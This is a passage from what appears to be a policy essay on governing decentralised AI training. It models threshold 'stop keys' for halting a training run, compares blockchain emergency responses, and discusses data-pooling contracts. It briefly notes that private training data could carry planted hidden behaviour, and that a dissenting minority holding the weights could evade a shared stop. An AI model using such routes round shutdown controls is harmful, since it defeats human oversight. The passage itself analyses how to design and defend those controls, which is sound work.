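A network could give stop keys to several parties and require a certain number of them to agree. Suppose there are nine keyholders. In a real emergency each would agree to stop with a probability of 80 per cent. At other times a rival or a government could talk each of them into it with a probability of 10 per cent. If k keys are needed and p is the probability for one keyholder, the chance of a stop is the sum, for every i from k to 9, of:

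C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from nine.

| Keys needed | Stop succeeds in an emergency | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99.9 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 3 | more than 99.9 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 98 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 9 | 13 per cent | almost never |

Requiring unanimity, which is close to how Long describes his own network, is by far the worst choice for safety. Three or five keys work well, but the calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently. If they all depended on the model's income, they might all hesitate for the same reason, so some should have no financial stake in the model.

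Blockchains have faced emergencies of this kind, and in two cases the less decentralised network responded faster and more completely. In October 2022 an attacker created about $570 million of false currency on BNB Chain. The network had only 26 active validators, and its organisers persuaded them to halt it within hours. In 2016 Ethereum took about five weeks, and a public argument, to reverse a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority rejected the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

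A dissenting minority in a training network could do the same if it had the weights and enough machines. This makes a shared stop much more useful during training than after an open release. Pluralis's expiring credentials suggest how a shared stop might work. If a quorum of independent keyholders had to renew them, instead of Pluralis alone, a run would end by default once the quorum declined to renew. The software would have to enforce this, and members would have to be unable to assemble the model elsewhere. Keeping the weights inside the network would make a model easier to stop, but it would remove the protection that open weights give to people who lose access.

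Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, quotes an essay for the Cosmos Institute by Alex Chalmers, who thinks community-run models will never match the leading laboratories. Chalmers would rather have professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern how people use AI in their own fields, so that a laboratory would have to satisfy many authorities and couldn't just capture one regulator. States would still coordinate on dangerous capabilities and the security of frontier weights. This could check the laboratories' political power without any new training network, but Chalmers accepts that the production of frontier models would stay as concentrated as before.

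### A share for data holders

Between 2019 and 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, trained models together in a project called MELLODDY. Each had confidential records of how chemical compounds behaved in its laboratory tests. They used federated learning to train a shared set of layers, and each company added its own undisclosed final layers, so each ended up with a model fitted to its own research. Heyndrickx and colleagues reported in 2023 that the collaboration improved predictions, with diminishing gains as the data grew.

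This is the best evidence that rivals will pool the value of their data if a contract settles beforehand what each receives. The partners had lawyers, computers and similarly valuable datasets, and they wanted better predictions more than income. Hospitals could adopt the same structure, and their contract could also give them a percentage of any revenue or a vote on who may use the shared layers.

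Individuals have less bargaining power, though lawsuits can sometimes give them more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had leverage because Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement paid authors for past copying but gave them no continuing share in the model and no say in how Anthropic uses it.

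If competing data holders, such as hospitals or publishers, bargain together and agree on a price, a competition authority may treat them as a cartel. Musicians solved a similar problem with collecting societies, which license many composers' work at once and operate under special rules or court supervision. Governments would probably have to allow similar organisations for data.

Agreements of this kind help meet the third condition, and they can make a specialised model more competitive by adding data that nobody else has. Kryś and colleagues add that countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad. But keeping the data private makes the model harder to inspect. If outsiders can't see a hospital's records, they can't check them for errors, illegal material or an attempt to plant hidden behaviour. The contract would have to let an independent auditor examine the data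 on the hospital's premises.
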